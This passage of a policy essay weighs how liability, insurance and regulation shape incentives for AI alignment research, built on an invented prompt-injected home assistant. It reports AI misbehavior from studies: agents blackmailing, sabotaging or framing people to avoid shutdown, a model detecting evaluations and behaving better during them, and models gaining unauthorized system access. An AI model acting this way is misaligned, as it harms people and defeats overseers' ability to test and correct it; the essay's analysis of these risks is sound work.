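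That leaves €10 million of harm a year. A €30 million research program would make the model more resistant and prevent 90% of this harm, which is €9 million a year, or €45 million over five years. After paying for the program, society would gain €15 million. The table shows the costs over five years in millions of euros, assuming that the program works immediately and ignoring interest.

| What the company does | Total cost to society | Company's cost, fault-like rule | Company's cost, strict liability | Company's cost, strict liability with 40% of harm compensable |
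|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Adds the confirmation step | 70 | 20 | 70 | 40 |
| Adds the step and funds the research | 55 | 50 | 55 | 52 |

Under full strict liability, the company's costs equal society's, so it funds the research. Under the fault-like rule, the company owes nothing for the remaining harm, so the research would cost it €30 million and save it nothing, even though it would make users €45 million better off. Users might pay more for a safer assistant, but few of them can tell how well a model resists planted instructions.

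If the law compensates only 40% of the harm, the research saves the strictly liable company €18 million, so that company stops the research too. Even the confirmation step then saves nothing overall, since it costs €4 per user and reduces compensation by €4. The real share is unknown, but 40% may be plausible because the Product Liability Directive (PLD) doesn't cover stolen money or leaked data.

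The case for research also depends on other assumptions. The company breaks even only if at least two thirds of the harm is compensable. If all of it is, the program still needs at least a two-thirds chance of working. If the research takes two years to produce results, the three years of savings left in the five-year period total €27 million, which is less than the program costs.

Daughety and Reinganum (1992), in *Product Safety*, model safety research as repeated draws from a range of possible safety levels. The company tries a design, learns how safe it is, and decides whether to pay for another draw. In this model, a company that has to pay for more of the harm has more reason to keep trying. Alignment research is more like this process than like a program with a guaranteed result.

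The example understates the incentive to invest under fault-like rules, because it assumes that the company only uses its research to reduce its own liability. If the program succeeds, the better model becomes a feasible precaution, and a court can then find other manufacturers careless for not using it. They would have reason to pay up to €9 per user a year for the model, because it prevents that much harm. A developer that sells models to many manufacturers could therefore recover its costs even under a fault-like rule, provided that competitors cannot copy the method and courts notice the improvement, neither of which is certain.

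### Where the real rules fit in

The PLD does not require fault, but it makes a manufacturer pay only if its product was defective. How closely it resembles strict liability therefore depends on what safety the public is "entitled to expect". If courts hold that a home assistant must never obey a stranger, A pays for nearly all compensable harm and so gains from research that reduces that harm. If they hold that people are entitled only to the safety manufacturers can achieve, A can take every known precaution and owe nothing for the harm that still occurs. The PLD then has much the same effect as the fault-like rule in the example.

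American law is closer to the fault-like rule wherever the household has to prove a reasonable alternative design. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is also closer to that rule, because it fines companies for breaching their duties, and the fines do not depend on how much harm remains after a company complies. But the CRA does give A a reason to prevent theft and data leaks, which the PLD leaves out.

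The company that pays compensation often isn't the one that can do the research. Here, A pays the households, but B trains the model. A can pass on the incentive by paying more for a resistant model or by switching to one of B's competitors. B can also spread the cost of the research program over several manufacturers. Even if only 40% of the harm is compensable, two manufacturers the size of the one in the example would together save €36 million. That is more than the program costs, so B could fund it if both paid for the benefit. They are more likely to do so if customers can compare models, as Gray Swan's benchmark lets them do.

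### Whether liability keeps useful products off the market

Companies may respond to liability by selling fewer useful products instead of making their products safer. Economists have tested this, mostly with data on American manufacturers, and found that the response depends on how heavy the liability is and who bears it.

*Product liability, research and development, and innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared expected liability costs with research spending and new products among American manufacturers from 1980 to 1984. Higher liability costs went along with more product research when those costs were low to moderate, but with less when they were very high. For a company with average liability costs, the net effect was to raise research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on production methods, which fits the idea that companies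 were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But liability costs did not vary at random across companies, so other differences between industries may explain part of the pattern.

A study of medical implants offers better evidence on cause and effect. Around 1990, jaw implants coated with Teflon failed in many patients, and the small company that made them went bankrupt. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won, but its defense was expensive, and it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) uses this sudden rise in suppliers' risk as a natural experiment, comparing the change in implant patents with the change in patents for other medical devices (a method called difference-in-differences). Implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for the other devices,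 while suppliers' own patents on polymers showed no significant change.

DuPont's case is a warning about suing suppliers. B is in a similar position because it sells a general-purpose ingredient to manufacturers that may be unable to pay damages. If households sue B whenever A goes bankrupt, B might refuse to supply small companies. B is less likely than DuPont to leave the market entirely, because selling models is its main business, while implants were a tiny part of DuPont's. B would more likely forbid certain uses or charge more for them.

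In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), the same economists studied lawsuits against device makers themselves, combining records of lawsuits and new products for leading medical device companies. They report that after a lawsuit, both the defendant and other companies selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies' patenting did not slow. Litigation also appears to have led them to develop safer devices.

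Fewer new products may therefore be partly a good sign, since some that never reached the market might have been dangerous. None of these studies measured whether patients were better off overall, and none covered software, which a company can change after the sale. They suggest that very large or unpredictable liability can stop innovation, especially when it falls on a supplier that earns little from the risky use, but they do not support the claim that liability does so in general.

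### Companies that would prefer not to know

If tests can become evidence in court, a company may decide not to run them. A household can ask for A's injection tests under the PLD, and in the United States a record showing that the company knew of a danger can lead a jury to award punitive damages. The CRA also forbids selling a product with a *known* exploitable vulnerability, so each test A runs before launch may reveal another problem it has to solve before it can sell the product.

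Strict liability weakens this incentive because A pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, and testing can save it money by finding a cheap fix. The development risk defense does not reward ignorance either, since it depends on what anyone could have discovered. A company has more to gain from ignorance when its liability depends on what it knew.

The CRA partly counters the problem by requiring regular and effective tests. But a company can meet that duty with tests it expects to pass, without using an attacker as capable as the stronger version of Shade. Lawmakers could encourage harder tests by limiting the use of voluntary test results in claims for punitive damages. That would also deprive some injured people of their best evidence, so it seems justified only if they can recover ordinary compensation without proving what the company knew.

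### Restrictions and filters instead of better models

A company that wants to pay less compensation can also remove features or buy filters. In the invented example, €10 million of yearly harm remains after the confirmation step. If filters cost €1 per user a year and remove 80% of that harm, the company spends €5 million over five years and saves €40 million. Only €2 million of harm a year remains, so the research program would save €9 million over five years and cost €30 million. Even a company that pays for all the harm would buy the filters and drop the research.

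If the figures cover all the harm, this is the right decision. Nobody should spend €30 million on alignment research to stop boilers from overheating when a thermostat can do it. The purpose of the law is to reduce harm, which is no reason to require a better model where a good filter is enough.

The objection is stronger when a filter misses harm that the company does not pay for. A better-behaved model might help in every product that uses it, even those with no filter, and in situations nobody foresaw. A filter trained to spot planted instructions will probably not stop an agent from deleting files by mistake. Filters can also interfere with each other, as Anthropic's did in its coding tests. A company that counts only its own expected damages will tend to invest too little in general improvements, because others receive much of the benefit.

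### Harm that no company could pay for

Liability works least well for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth €10 billion releases a model with a one in 10,000 chance of causing €1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is €100 million. But the company would go bankrupt after paying €10 billion, so its own expected loss is only €1 million. It would not spend €2 million to remove the risk, even though everyone else would benefit by far more than that.

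*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes like this one, after which compensation would not be feasible. Weil proposes imposing the missing liability earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose the same model has a one in ten chance of causing a modest accident that goes to court. If the court added €990 million in punitive damages, the company's expected liability would rise by €99 million, and it would have reason to take almost the whole risk seriously.

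The arithmetic works only if the court can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts' estimates of such chances differ by very large factors. Existing law is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. Courts in most EU countries do not award them in ordinary cases, and the PLD provides only for compensation. Weil himself writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current American law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

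Weil also concedes, in the discussion of that post, that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. For example, a developer could stop its model from misbehaving in ways that lead to lawsuits without removing the underlying tendency. He would therefore tie punitive damages to how closely the small harm correlates with the catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into outside servers while pursuing its task might justify a large award, while an assistant that overheats a boiler would not. This refinement is sensible, but it would make the court's job even harder.

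*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. Weil disagrees with three other scholars, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. His proposal also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurance would increase what a company can pay, though no insurer could cover €1 trillion. For harm of that size, rules that apply before a release seem more promising than any lawsuit afterwards.

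### What insurers are willing to cover

Insurance affects incentives for smaller harms too. If A were insured, making its assistant safer would save it money only if the premium depended on safety. In that case, the insurer would pass some of the savings on to A and might insist on precautions such as a temperature limit. Without insurance, A would pay for the harm itself, but only until it ran out of money. A company with assets of €1 million has little reason to care whether an attack causes €1 million or €4 million of damage.

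In 2026, American insurers mostly chose to exclude the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced new exclusions for generative AI in January. Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use three of them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from the general liability policies that most businesses hold. B's model plainly meets the definition quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, which includes any model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses".

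The exclusions are optional, as Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) notes, and other policies may still cover some losses. A cyber policy might cover a data leak, for instance. But according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*, some insurers go further than Verisk and use "absolute" exclusions, which remove cover whenever the use or development of AI is involved.

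Many policies still do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that this silence could leave claims in dispute. Exclusions will not end the disputes either. They typically apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. In the boiler fire, for example, the model sent the command, but the fire would not have happened if A had limited the temperature. An insurer could therefore argue that the fire arose out of the model's command and is excluded, while A could argue that it arose out of the missing limit and is covered.

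Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, said in November that many companies had lost their existing cover without noticing and that most had not bought AI-specific policies to replace it. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, also reports her figure that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in that figure, but it fits what is known about prompt injection, which needs no stolen password or unpatched server. It may also help explain why insurers hesitate, since they usually set premiums by checking for precautions that have reduced past losses, and they have little experience of which precautions work for AI agents.

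The San Francisco startup Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor all the AI agents a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that watches what agents do has better information than one that relies on a questionnaire. Because it covers the losses, it also has a reason to stop harmful actions, but it does this by controlling the agent from outside rather than by improving the model.

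### Whether the money buys better behavior

Even a company with good reason to fund alignment may spend the money on the wrong thing, as Anthropic's experience with its older models shows. In tests using fictional scenarios, an AI agent could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training the agent not to do these things.

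Kutasov and colleagues began with the obvious method, training the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI behaved well. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

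They then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This produced the same improvement on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the model also did better on an older version of the broad audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should act and why), misbehavior rose to 19%.

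A buyer or regulator who saw only the test scores would have rated the two methods about equally, because only the separate audit revealed the difference. In this case the better method was also cheaper to run, so the company had a financial incentive to use it. But the company first had to discover the method, which it could do only because it also measured something it had not trained for.

Later results are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports testing a related idea on a model similar to o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, another on the same number about AIs that chose badly, and a third on neither set. The versions differed as expected on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, the differences mostly disappeared, and on some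 tests the version trained on bad behavior did better. OpenAI left out ordinary safety training and used different documents from Anthropic's, so the two companies' results do not contradict each other, but they show that a plausible method can work in one company's setup and fail in another's.

The documents a model is trained on first can also change what it learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values.

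The most encouraging evidence comes from failures that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten such failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

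If such results carry over to commercial models, some alignment research will become very cheap. A program that costs €3 million instead of €30 million would be worthwhile even for a company that pays for only 40% of the harm. But the savings will be largest for failures that have a benchmark, and companies already have the most reason to fix those.

The outlook is worse for behavior in unfamiliar situations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update appeared in December 2026, seven months after Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, so the more general methods had evidently not solved the problem.

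Most of this research is about models that make bad decisions on their own, and it may not apply equally to prompt injection. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the problem makes sense for a narrow weakness, such as a specific jailbreak. But susceptibility to strangers' instructions is a broad weakness, and the large gap between the two Shade attackers' results suggests that resistance to familiar attacks does not reliably carry over to new ones either.

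### Rules that reward passing tests

A company that needs a certificate will train for whatever test it has to pass. If the standards for the CRA prescribed a fixed list of attacks, A could ask B to train the model on that list, and the assistant could pass while remaining almost as exposed to attack as before. The certificate might even do harm, because A would have less reason to limit what the assistant can do.

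A model can also pass a test that no one trained it to pass. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, recounts how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations. The model had detected that it was being tested and behaved much better as a result. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected emissions tests and polluted less during them, but engineers had written the software to do that. With a language model, the company itself may not realize that the score is misleading.

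Examiners can make this harder by keeping some tests secret, replacing them often and letting an independent attacker adapt. They can also look inside the model. According to Lindsey, this is becoming more important partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an examiner who reads only the written reasoning will miss more.

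Tests are still reliable for the parts of a product that ordinary software controls, such as a thermostat limit, because these work the same way whether or not they are being tested. A rule that rewards passing tests therefore works best if it gives most credit for such limits and treats the model's own score as weak evidence.

Liability has an advantage here, because A pays for the fire regardless of the model's score. No one can train a model to avoid lawsuits without also preventing the accidents that lead to them, at least the ones victims notice. The drawback is delay, since a serious accident may happen years after the training decision that caused it, when the company has already replaced the model several times.

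### Pressure that does not come from liability

Some of the most expensive safety decisions of 2026 had little visible connection to liability. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he heads, had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. No court or regulator had ordered either step. Holding back a new model probably costs Anthropic far more than compensating a few households for burned boilers.

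Public embarrassment also gives companies a reason to invest in alignment. In security tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made within about a month, when a lawsuit over the incidents would hardly have reached its first hearing. It attributes the incidents partly to weak operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for a narrow task.

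Voluntary steps can also cover harms that nobody could sue over, such as a catastrophe that bankrupts the company. But the release pause depends on better misuse filters, so it mainly gives Anthropic a reason to improve those. Better filters may leave a model just as steerable as before. The company can also end the pause whenever it likes, and its competitors can sell new models in the meantime. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

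Amodei's answer is legislation that would bind every developer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The proposed principles can be judged separately from that optimism, and include risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Such an evaluator could find out whether the company had trained its model on cases like the test, which nobody could tell from the score alone.
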